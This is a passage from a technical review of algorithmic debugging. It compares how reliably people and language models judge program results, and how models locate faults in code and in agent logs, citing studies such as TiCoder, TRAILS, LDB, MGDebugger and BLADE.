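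All participants could copy the candidates and run them, so the 0.40 is not a score for reading alone. In a task without questions, one participant ran nothing and picked a wrong candidate. Two others wrote their own tests for the same task and also chose wrongly, because none of their tests exposed the fault.

Careful reading still succeeded for one participant, who worked through every candidate mentally, identified the bug in each faulty one and then ran tests to confirm it. This participant took longer than most but got all three tasks right. Across all participants, though, Fakhoury and colleagues found no correlation between time taken and correctness.

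TiCoder's questions are about the result of a whole function and help the user choose between several versions of it. Unlike the questions in algorithmic debugging, they don't follow an execution tree to find a faulty routine inside a larger program. The functions were also exercises for beginners, much smaller and simpler than a program of a million lines.

TiCoder and algorithmic debugging share a way of choosing questions. Outside the experiment, TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidate programs most evenly, so that either answer removes about half of them. Divide and query applies the same idea to the calls in one run instead of to versions of a program.

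They also have the same weakness. TiCoder treats each answer as final, so one wrong answer removes the correct candidate. The programmer can then succeed only by saying that none of the remaining candidates is right. Fakhoury and colleagues consider this a critical risk and recommend letting users skip questions.

### How often people answer wrongly

One task shows how the form of a question can affect the answer. The function had to find the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right result is 0. Everyone said yes when TiCoder displayed 0 and asked whether it was correct, but half the participants answered 3 when it displayed only the list.

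The mistake is easy to make because 3 is the first gap people notice in the list. Algorithmic debugging displays the result, so its questions resemble the easier kind. But the result displayed here was correct, and it may have reminded people that counting starts from 0. A faulty program could return 3 instead. Fakhoury and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge that result, but people who would have given 3 themselves would probably accept it, and the debugger would then receive a wrong "yes".

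Displaying a wrong result does not always mislead people. Everyone who saw `Hello_world` with the result True rejected it. One of the five who had to supply the result themselves wrongly gave True.

Supplying a result conveys more than a yes or no, so it would be the better method if people never made mistakes. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with a simulated user that took its answers from the reference solutions. On one set of exercises, the first function GPT-4 offered was correct 67% of the time. This rose to 82% after one pass/fail question, and to 85% after one question in which the simulated user could also correct a wrong result. With real people, pass/fail questions did better, at 0.84 compared with 0.64 for supplying the result.

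Neither experiment measured error rates precisely enough to predict how a long session would go. In TiCoder's pass/fail version, 15 people judged two results each. Even if all 30 answers had been right, the true error rate could be close to 10%, since people who are wrong 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. At a 10% error rate, most ten-question sessions would contain a mistake.

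The students who used Enlighten answered some questions incorrectly. On average, they needed 67% more questions than a user who answered every one correctly. In the simulation, a user who accepted wrong values 30% of the time needed only 43% more, although the faults were different from those the students debugged.

About 17 of the 24 students needed exactly as many questions as the perfect user. If the 67% increase is an average over students, the other seven needed more than three times as many on average. Some students probably misunderstood what a routine was for and then misjudged several of its results, which would explain this uneven spread better than a small, equal chance of error on every question. Asking such a student the same question again would not help much, but asking a second person might.

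Tutoring systems use such misunderstandings. Caballero and colleagues describe systems that run a correct program and ask a student to judge its results. Since the program has no bug, the search ends at a routine that the student has misunderstood. In an audit, nobody knows in advance whether the program or the person is wrong, so if the search ends at a routine that looks correct, that may be a reason to reread the request.

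A tool can ask the auditor for fewer judgements by asking about general rules instead of single results. It can observe many runs and propose invariants, which are statements that held in every run. From the invoice program, it might propose that `discount` returns 0 whenever the amount is 100 or less. If the auditor accepts this, the tool can use it to answer any number of later questions. But *Understanding User Understanding*, by Staats, Hong and colleagues, points out that someone first has to tell the correct invariants from the incorrect ones. This one is incorrect because it describes what the faulty code does. An auditor who accepted it would wrongly approve the result for every member's order of exactly 100.

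## How often language models judge a result correctly

On short functions with a clear description, current language models wrongly accept about 1% of faulty programs and wrongly reject about 4% of correct ones. These figures are for judging whole programs, but an oracle judges one result of one routine at a time.

Nobody seems to have published both how often a current model accepts a wrong result and how often it rejects a correct one when judging single results, so the evidence has to come from similar tasks. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found only 16 in which a language model judged results itself. In 65 of the others, the model wrote a test or another kind of check that other software then applied.

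### Error rates of current models

The newest figures come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), which tested six models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families. Each model judged whether each of 1,036 short Python and Java programs met its written requirement. In one version of the task the models gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain any fault and propose a fix. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

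| Model | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 16.0% |

Many of these rejections were justified. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the programs labelled correct and found that 79 of them were faulty. With the labels corrected, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. They accepted 1.0% and 0.8% of faulty programs, respectively. The corrected rejection rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in the programs that the models had rejected.

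If a model judged single results equally well, it would have about a 72% chance of completing a ten-question session without a mistake, assuming eight of the results were right and two were wrong. Most of its mistakes would be false noes, which the simulation of Enlighten left out.

Older models did much worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag repeated, tested five of them. By Farrag's calculation, they rejected an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct and accepted 11.5% of those labelled faulty. The six newer models rejected 14.9% and accepted 6.8% when scored the same way, with mislabelled programs included.

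*Delulu* (2026) reports a stricter measure for models released between those two groups. A judge had to accept the correct way of filling a gap in code and reject an incorrect one. GPT-5.2-Codex did both in 56–90% of cases, depending on the kind of error, and GLM-4.7 in 17–42%. Nobody had yet checked the labels by running the code, so some judgments counted as mistakes may be correct.

Judging one result is in one respect easier than judging a program, because the oracle has to consider only one input. But a reader who sees `amount > 100` in the code can compare it directly with the shop's rule, while an oracle given only `discount(100, member) = 0` has to work out that the result should have been 10. All the programs in these tests came with a written requirement, which a helper routine such as `clean` may not have.

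### Judging results without seeing the code

Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, tested a task very close to an oracle's. Their system, TRAILS, has a model invent varied inputs from a program's description, then runs the program on them. The model then sees the description, one input and its output, but not the code, and says whether the output is correct. TRAILS accepts the program if the model judges enough of its outputs correct.

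In one example, a program that predicts whether Alice or Bob will win a coin game wrongly answered Bob for one input. A model that read the code followed its logic, also arrived at Bob and accepted the program. When the model was given only the rules, the input and the answer, it noticed that Alice moves first and should have won.

The table compares TRAILS with the same models reading the code and reasoning step by step. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Both sets of problems come from programming contests.

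| Model | LiveCodeBench, reading | LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | CoCoClaNeL, reading | CoCoClaNeL, TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral-Small-24B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Judging results worked better than reading the code in all six comparisons, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from hiding the code. With TRAILS, the model judged up to nine outputs per program, while the model reading the code gave one verdict. TRAILS also used 12 to 22 times as much text, partly because the models had to repair inputs that made the programs crash. Tambon and Papadakis chose the passing mark after seeing which one gave the best scores, so the scores for TRAILS are slightly higher than they would be on new problems.

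They give no error rates for single answers, but the 80% passing mark is some indication of how reliable those answers were. A program with nine tested outputs could still pass if the model rejected one of them. If the model never made mistakes, one rejected output would show that the program was faulty. The lenient mark probably worked well because the models sometimes rejected correct outputs.

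These models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. TRAILS also missed faults for reasons unrelated to judgement. It discarded inputs that crashed the program, even when the crash was the fault, and sometimes no input reached the faulty case.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, come closer to measuring how often single answers are correct. They wrote plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library and had five models write code that predicts the right outcome, without seeing the library's code. DeepSeek-V3's predictions matched the requirement in 88.9% of test cases, Llama 3's in 87.0% and Mistral 7B's in 66.2%. The pilot was small and the models are now old, but it shows how much accuracy can vary between models.

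### Confusing what code does with what it should do

A model shown the line `amount > 100` may conclude that an order of exactly 100 should get no discount, and so wrongly judge the result correct.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests that language models write. They used five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and faulty programs produced by other language-model runs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Models that saw only the task description detected about 25% of the faults. Also showing them the faulty code lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points.

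Models that had both the description and the code did only 1.9 points better than models that had the code alone, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Telling the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not make up for the loss.

The tests written from the description ran no more of the code than the others, and in many cases they triggered the faulty behaviour less often. Their advantage therefore seems to come from their expected results. The 25% is low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that few of the existing tests exposed. It is not comparable with the 99% of faulty programs that the models in Farrag's experiment rejected.

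Models can also write tests that require faulty behaviour. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. In one case, the fault made a routine raise an error when called with its default settings, and the test passed only if the routine raised that error.

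The procedure made this outcome more likely, because the model had to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. But many test-writing tools work that way. A debugger that used such tests to answer its questions would accept the planted faults several times as often as it would catch them.

In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) removed the expected results from existing tests for 36 real Java bugs and had two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, supply new ones. The new tests distinguished the faulty version from the corrected one in 41% of runs when the models saw only the rest of the test, and in 54% when they also saw the whole class containing the routine. This seems at first to favour showing the code.

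Only 49% of the models' Java tests compiled when the models had seen no code, compared with 76% when they had seen the class. Among the tests that compiled, about 83% of those written without the code worked, and 70% of those written with it did. This doesn't prove that hiding the code helped, because the tests that compiled without it may have been the easier ones. But the results suggest that the models needed the code mainly to learn the program's names and data types, which a debugger could supply without showing how each routine works.

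Algorithmic debugging has an advantage over reading the code here, because its questions still make sense when the code is hidden from whoever answers them.

### Being swayed by the result on display

A model that cannot see the code still sees the result it produced, and may be inclined to accept that result simply because it is there. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which mentioning a number in a question moved models' answers towards that number. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor instructions to ignore the number removed the effect.

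A misleading comment can outweigh even evidence that the model has checked. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judged whether another AI system had moved a database's contents correctly. The model inspected the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But when a supposed expert's note wrongly described the job as failed, the model deferred to the note, and its score for the job fell from 0.99 to 0.70. Showing the oracle which routine the debugger has flagged might cause the same kind of mistake.

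Neither source tested models on the results of individual routines. Farrag did show models what a program returned on the examples in its requirement, next to the correct values. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 percentage points, though with the corrected labels the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. It did not make the models accept more faulty programs. However, an oracle normally has to work out the correct values itself.

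A debugger could avoid this influence by asking the model what `discount(100, member)` should return and then doing its own comparison with the recorded 0. The model would then have to produce a result instead of checking one.

### Losing track of a calculation

A model can interpret a requirement correctly and still get the result wrong. In Ma and Eisty's experiment, all five models did badly on a requirement that involved counting a number's digits to choose a suitable number type, but handled a time-zone lookup perfectly.

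Tambon and Papadakis give the example of a program that uses a loop to find the smallest number of letters to change so that no two neighbouring letters are the same or next to each other in the alphabet. For "abc", the program correctly returns 1, since changing the "b" is enough. A model that traced the code missed a condition that ends the loop early, so it got 2. An oracle given only "abc" and 1 would not have needed to trace the loop.

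*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 19% of the wrongful rejections it examined to the judging model misunderstanding statements in the code. Algorithmic debugging avoids this cause of error, but judging a call near the top of the tree can still involve a long calculation. Calls lower down usually involve less work.

A model that can run programs could calculate the intended result with its own code, but access to a computer is not enough by itself. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while reviewing 300 programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own repaired version, not the program under review. It caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

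### Filling a gap in the requirement with a guess

Sometimes the description does not determine the right result. Fakhoury and colleagues took their underscore task from a description that asks only whether a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The reference solution rejects `aa_bb_cc`, but a model that had only the description could reasonably accept or reject it.

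Results with several correct forms cause similar trouble. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of sorting items when some have equal values. Unless the requirement specifies their order, items with equal values may come out in any order relative to each other, so an oracle that requires the original order will reject correct results.

A model asked to fill in the missing rules of a specification can invent wrong ones. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) discusses `clamp`, a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. A person's specification required an error if the lower limit is above the upper. A model's specification left this case out, so tests based on it missed the fault. When the researchers told the model to look for unusual cases, the tests found all the faults, but false alarms rose to 33% because some of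 the model's rules about errors were wrong.

When Konstantinou and colleagues made descriptions less precise, tests written from them still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the faulty code together.

The oracle could also answer "don't know", but Farrag's models and TRAILS had to choose between two verdicts. Simply adding the option may not help much. According to research summarised in *Who Makes the Decision?*, models tend to answer whether or not the evidence is sufficient.

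### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking a result is easier than producing it for some routines, but not for all. Checking that a list of a thousand numbers is in order takes one pass, while sorting it takes more work. For `discount(100, member) = 0`, however, the only obvious check is to calculate the discount, so displaying the result saves no work.

Several experiments show that models have difficulty producing correct expected results. In *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1 nano wrote tests from descriptions. On six of seven sets of tasks, 80–91% of the incorrect tests were wrong because of the expected result, not the choice of input. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that even when models had a description and inputs that triggered the faults, their tests detected at most about 30% of faults in LLM-written code, though the researchers had kept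 only the hardest faults.

Farrag's models also did better at checking than at repairing. They rejected 99% of faulty programs, and 93.1% of the fixes they proposed for those programs passed the tests, or 85.1% with the strictest tests. But a faulty program is easier to reject by luck than to repair, because a model that rejected everything would catch every faulty program, while no such shortcut produces a working repair.

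When the models wrongly rejected a correct program, 28.9% of their replacements failed the tests or did not run. In these cases, a mistake in checking led them to replace a correct program with a faulty one.

None of these experiments had the same model both judge and produce the results of the same calls, so they don't show whether a model is better at judging results than at producing them. The programmers who tried TiCoder did better with yes-or-no questions than when they had to supply results, but the same may not be true of models.

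### When the writer is also the oracle

If the same model writes `discount` and then judges its results, it may misread the shop's rule the same way both times. Using a different model as the oracle helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

No experiment here measured this for oracles directly, but two looked at programs written from the same description. An oracle that works out a result for itself is much like a second program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes. They had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch program and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

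Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results with twelve models and 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. A different model from the one that wrote the code is therefore a better oracle, but it will still share many of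 that model's mistakes.

Models may also favour code that resembles their own. The eight models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* judged human-written code more harshly than code from language models, perhaps because the human code looked less familiar. Hiding the code should keep its style from influencing the verdict, but the judge could still misunderstand the task in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

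Starting a new conversation helps even with the same model. In another part of their experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues placed a faulty program in a conversation as the model's own earlier answer, then asked the model for tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the description in a new conversation.

An oracle should therefore be a different model from the one that wrote the code, work in a separate conversation, and be given the user's original request instead of the code. If the request is unclear, both models may still make the same guess about what it means, and then only someone who knows what the user wanted can correct it.

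## Systems in which a language model does the debugging

Qiu and colleagues replaced Shapiro's oracle with a language model. The model solved more puzzles when it could inspect a faulty program's intermediate results than when it saw only the wrong final result. The researchers did not measure how often it correctly identified the faulty code. Other researchers have had models check programs block by block, or the logs of AI agents step by step, with mixed results.

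### Shapiro's method with a model as the oracle

Qiu and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has two to five examples, each showing a grid of coloured cells and the grid it should turn into. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to one to three new grids. In this system the model writes its proposed rule as a Prolog program. The fault can therefore be in the proposed rule, even if the program implements that rule correctly.

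The symptom is a wrong output grid for one of the examples. The correct grid is already known, so the model doesn't have to judge the root of the execution tree, but it must still decide what the result of every routine below the root should have been.

The tree comes from a meta-interpreter, a Prolog program that runs other Prolog programs and records their calls. It leaves out uninformative library calls and stops at a maximum depth, so the tree fits in a prompt.

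The model receives the tree along with its program, the expected and actual grids, and a list of the cells that differ. The prompt also contains four rules for finding a buggy node by searching from the top down. The model applies them to the whole tree in a single reply and then rewrites the entire program.

The new version can change much more than one routine. In one example, the first program placed copies of a shape at positions it calculated from the columns of certain marker cells. The next program counted the groups of marker cells and placed that many copies side by side. It no longer used the routine that calculated the positions, though that routine may have worked as the model intended.

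The model writes a first program and then has up to nine attempts to repair it, stopping early if a program gets every example right. Between attempts, the system keeps the two programs that get the most examples right. The system does eight of these runs in parallel from different random starting points, and a vote among the eight final programs selects two. The puzzle counts as solved if either of them gives the right answer.

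### What the execution trees added

Qiu and colleagues measured the benefit of the trees by also running a version that gave the model only the wrong outputs and error messages. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | First programs | Repair without trees | Repair with trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 34.03 | 49.17 | 56.67 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 31.11 | 43.33 | 53.33 |
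| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 85.00 | not reported | 98.33 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning setting | 8.33 | not reported | 30.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.75 | not reported | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83 | not reported | 2.50 |

With the trees, Gemini-3-Flash solved about 9 more of the 120 puzzles and Gemini-3-Pro about 12 more. When the researchers repeated the full procedure ten times, the scores typically varied by about one percentage point or less, so luck is unlikely to explain these gains. Ordinary feedback accounted for more than half of the overall improvement with both models.

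GPT-5.5 went from 102 solved puzzles to 118, but without a row for ordinary feedback, we can't tell how many of the 16 additional puzzles were solved because of the trees. Even for the Gemini models, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trees from that of the four rules, because the version without trees also lacked the rules.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired programs that Gemini-3-Pro had written, which raised the share of solved puzzles from 27.92% to 42.92%. Claude solved only 5% when it started from its own programs. A model can therefore help debug programs that it could not have written, which fits the system's premise that checking one step is easier than producing a whole solution. But Claude had the ordinary feedback as well as the trees, so it might have made many of the same repairs without the trees.

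Qiu and colleagues then tried two sets of 500 puzzles modelled on the matrices in intelligence tests, in which the solver works out the pattern in a table and fills in the missing entry. They used Qwen3-Coder and allowed at most two rounds of repair. They also had it write programs in Python, without trees.

| | I-RAVEN-X | A-I-RAVEN style |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog, first program | 34.0% | 28.2% |
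| Prolog, repair without trees | 39.6% | 34.0% |
| Prolog, repair with trees | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Python, first program | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Python, repair without trees | 81.6% | 88.6% |

The trees raised the Prolog scores by 49 and 60 percentage points, far more than on ARC-AGI-2. But without trees, Qwen3-Coder did much better in Python than in Prolog, so the trees may mostly have made up for its difficulties with Prolog. Prolog with trees beat Python without them by only 7 and 5 points. The researchers did not test Python with trees, which would have been more informative for an audit because people are far more likely to ask language models for Python than for Prolog.

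### Inspecting a tree instead of answering questions

In an ordinary session, the oracle answers one question at a time and the tool works out what follows from the answers. In the ARC-AGI-2 experiment, the model did both jobs, and nothing forced it to follow the rules. There is a precedent in debugging by people, as Drabent thinks a tool need only extract the tree and give the user a convenient way to explore it.

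An unreliable oracle benefits from seeing the whole tree at once. If the model accepts a result and then finds something odd further down, it can revise its answer, whereas an ordinary tool would already have discarded that part of the tree. The disadvantage is that the model has to read thousands of nodes, unless someone shortens the tree first, while divide and query needed answers about only a dozen or so in the Fibonacci run.

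Shortening the tree can hide the fault. Prolog's `findall` command collects every solution to a query in a list. In the code that Qiu and colleagues publish, each `findall` becomes a single node without children. One of their example programs calls a routine named `shapes_above` only from inside `findall`. If `shapes_above` were faulty, the tree would contain the wrong list but no call to `shapes_above`, and the fault would be attributed to the step that built the list.

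The matrix puzzle experiments allowed up to five "oracle questions" per puzzle, so the model may have answered individual questions there. But Qiu and colleagues did not score its answers in either experiment. They counted solved puzzles, which is an uncertain guide to how well the model located faults. A model that rewrites the whole program can solve the puzzle even if it misidentifies the faulty routine, and it can also fail to repair a routine it identified correctly.

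### Checking a program block by block

Two systems from 2024 had models check Python programs in parts. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) introduced LDB, which divides a program into blocks, stretches of code that always run from first line to last. LDB runs a test that the program fails and records the variables' values after each block. The model then checks whether each block did what the task requires, and rewrites the program. LDB repeats these steps until the program passes the available tests or ten rounds are complete.

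One task was to check that a list is in ascending order and contains no number more than twice. The model accepted the blocks that checked the order. It rejected the block containing `lst.count(x) > 1`, which disallows any number that appears twice, and changed the 1 to a 2.

The reasoning resembles Shapiro's. If the values before a block are right and the values after it are wrong, the fault is in that block, just as it would be in a buggy node with one child. LDB doesn't use this reasoning to ask fewer questions, though. The model judges all the recorded blocks in one reply, and if a loop makes the record too long, LDB includes only some of the blocks.

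With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the share of correct programs on HumanEval from 73.8% to 82.9%. Having the model explain its code line by line, without recorded values, raised it to 81.1%. The difference is three of the 164 tasks. On a set of translations from C++ to Python, where the original programs supplied the expected results, LDB reached 87.7% and the best method without recorded values reached 86.1%.

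Zhong and colleagues also tried dividing programs into functions instead of blocks. This used the most text, took about eight rounds per program and worked less well. But a typical HumanEval solution is one short function, so dividing it into functions leaves it almost whole. The result would count more against algorithmic debugging, which usually works with whole routines, if the programs had been longer.

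LDB needs a failing test. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether a model could correct a program from its intermediate values without knowing whether the final result was right. An auditor who has not yet seen a failure would need a model that can do this.

### Checking helper routines from the bottom up

*From Code to Correctness* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MGDebugger, in which a model first splits the faulty function into a tree of small helper routines. The model uses the tests for the whole program to work out inputs and expected results for each helper. MGDebugger then runs the helpers' tests, starting with the helpers that call no others. If a helper fails, the model writes out step by step what its code does and repairs it before moving up to the routines that call it. This is close to Shapiro's single stepping, with repairs added.

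The model has to decide what each helper should return, as the shop's owner had to do for `clean`. Shi and colleagues checked these decisions by hand for 38 programs and found that 291 of 312 tests were correct (about 93%). This directly measures how well a model can supply the intended behaviour of helpers, though the exercises were short and the model could see the code.

Correct tests can still be poor at finding faults. When the researchers made small deliberate changes to the code, the tests detected only 9.2% of them. Their inputs came from the few tests available for the whole program, so many of those inputs probably never reached the changed behaviour.

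Shi and colleagues compared MGDebugger with other methods, including LDB, on faulty programs that three small models had written for HumanEval problems. Reflexion, one of the other methods, has the model write notes about what went wrong and consult them in later attempts. The table gives the share of the faulty programs that each method repaired.

| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CodeQwen1.5 | Codestral |
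|---|---|---|---|
| Saying only that the program is wrong | 23.7% | 38.5% | 52.5% |
| LDB, by block | 31.6% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Reflexion | 60.5% | 48.7% | 45.0% |
| MGDebugger | 76.3% | 64.1% | 77.5% |

With two of the three models, LDB did worse than just telling the model that the program was wrong. On a second set, of 164 faulty functions, it did worse with all three. A record of intermediate values evidently doesn't help every model, and a long one may distract a small model from the task.

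MGDebugger did better than the other methods with every model, and splitting the program helped considerably. With DeepSeek-Coder, it repaired 29 of 38 faulty programs, compared with 20 when the researchers removed the step-by-step treatment of helpers. The comparison with other methods is uneven, though. Each method had ten rounds, but one round of MGDebugger is a complete pass through all the helpers, with new tests for each, so it could use the model many more times.

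Shi and colleagues also replaced the model's account of what the code did with values recorded from a real run. The share of correct programs fell from 94.5% to 92.7%, a difference of three programs. They report that the repair rate fell from 76.3% to 47.4%. But a repair rate of 47.4% is inconsistent with 92.7% of the programs being correct, which would require a rate of about 68%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that using real values makes debugging worse.

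MGDebugger also repaired 129 bugs from one collection of real Java bugs, more than the specialised repair tools in the comparison. The researchers told it where each bug was, so this result doesn't measure how well it finds bugs.

### Whole logs, single steps and binary search

Research on AI agents compares asking local questions with reading everything more directly. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task, and several agents can work together. Their log records each message and action. When the task fails, someone has to find the step that caused the failure.

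*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed tasks. According to *StepFinder* (2026), 58 of the logs came from a carefully designed team of agents and 126 from teams assembled by software. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

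GPT-4o then looked for these errors in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log and named a step. In the second, it went through the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it identified. In the third, a binary search, it chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error, then repeated this with that half. The researchers also tried a combination in which the model used the whole log to pick an agent and then checked only that agent's steps. The table gives the results for the 58 logs and the number of tokens used, which are the small pieces of text by which providers charge.

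| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 57.02% | 4.39% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 43.97% | 6.90% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 35.96% | 7.90% | 87,720 |
| Whole log, then one agent's steps | 57.02% | 12.28% | 149,177 |

Reading the whole log identified the agent most often and the step least often. But the advantage of going step by step was only about two logs, and random guessing would have found the right step 4.16% of the time. On the other 126 logs, all three basic methods did worse than random guessing unless the model was given the right answer to the task.

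### Why a log is harder to search than an execution tree

The binary search in this experiment has little in common with divide and query except that both halve the search. Divide and query uses an execution tree, which records which results each call relied on, so confirming one result can rule out a call and everything beneath it. A log only lists steps in order, so the model has to consider every step in it to decide which half contains the error.

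It is also harder to say what a step in a log should have produced. An agent looking for a fact could reasonably start with any of several searches, and a later agent can correct an earlier one's mistake. Several mistakes may have contributed to the failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark whose expert labels allow for more than one view of what caused a failure.

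GPT-4o's low scores are a poor guide to how well a model would do with an execution tree. The routines in a program have more clearly defined purposes, and the tool can determine which calls to rule out after each answer.

### Later results with newer models

With a newer model, reading the whole log found the right step most often. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, repeated the comparison on 1,228 logs, including the original 184, without telling the model the right answers to the tasks. They used Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing a reply. The table gives the share of logs in which each method found the right step.

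| Logs | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, designed team (58) | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, generated teams (126) | 50.0% | 39.7% | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| Average over all five sets | 52.0% | 48.5% | 47.7% | 57.6% |

BLADE, their own system, combines local questions with a reading of the whole log. Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, which recovers some of the structure that an execution tree would have recorded. BLADE then picks up to two of those earlier steps and asks whether the later step used them correctly. Finally, Jev reads the whole log with these findings and chooses the decisive step.

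In one of their examples, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. In an execution tree, that agent's step would be a buggy node because it received a correct result and produced a wrong one, but the steps of agents that repeated the mistake would not be buggy nodes.

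Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the local questions on four sets. Adding the answers to an outline of which steps relied on which improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Asking about every pair of steps was no more accurate on three of the four sets, even though BLADE asked only 13–23% as many questions. Like Enlighten, BLADE treats the answers as evidence, and in its final reading BLADE can still choose a step that the local questions did not flag.

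Most of these logs, all but the original 184, come from Who&When Pro and contain artificial faults. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, each was made by inserting one error into a successful run and was kept only if the task then failed. This limits what the averages can show, because an inserted error can stand out in ways that a natural one does not.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. For two of the systems in Who&When Pro, it found the inserted error in 95–100% of logs, using each step's reasoning in isolation. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the logs from one of those systems and found the error in 56–59% of them. The classifier could not compare a step with earlier ones, so it must have identified the error from its wording.

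Guo and colleagues used logs from three other systems and removed data fields that gave away where the error was, but the wording could still have helped to locate it. Natural errors are much harder to recognise from the wording. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that a classifier reading one turn at a time located 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could also see all the earlier turns, located 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A test with inserted errors can therefore make local checks look better than they would be on natural ones. On the 184 logs of natural failures, BLADE found nine more of the decisive errors than reading the whole log did.

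None of these comparisons gave each method the same amount of computation. Every stage of BLADE includes the whole log, so BLADE processes the log at least three times, and this extra processing could account for some of the improvement. The cost would hardly matter in practice, since Guo and colleagues estimate a total of $1.90 for all 1,228 logs. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, going step by step used about five times as many tokens as reading the whole log. For the same price, GPT-4o could have read each log about five times and taken the most common answer.

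## What reading the code finds

Reading does not require a failing run, so a reader can start as soon as the code exists and can examine parts that no test has reached. In a recent evaluation, the best language model found 72% of known bugs in real projects, mostly by reading. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for people reading AI-written code, because recent experiments measured readers' opinions, choices or eye movements rather than how many bugs they found.

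### Finding a fault before anything fails

Farrag describes a review in which Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the largest number that divides two others. The function called itself with `gcd(a % b, b)` when it should have used `gcd(b, a % b)`. Haiku traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and found that the next call would repeat those inputs, so the function would never finish. An algorithmic debugger would have had trouble with a run that never ends.

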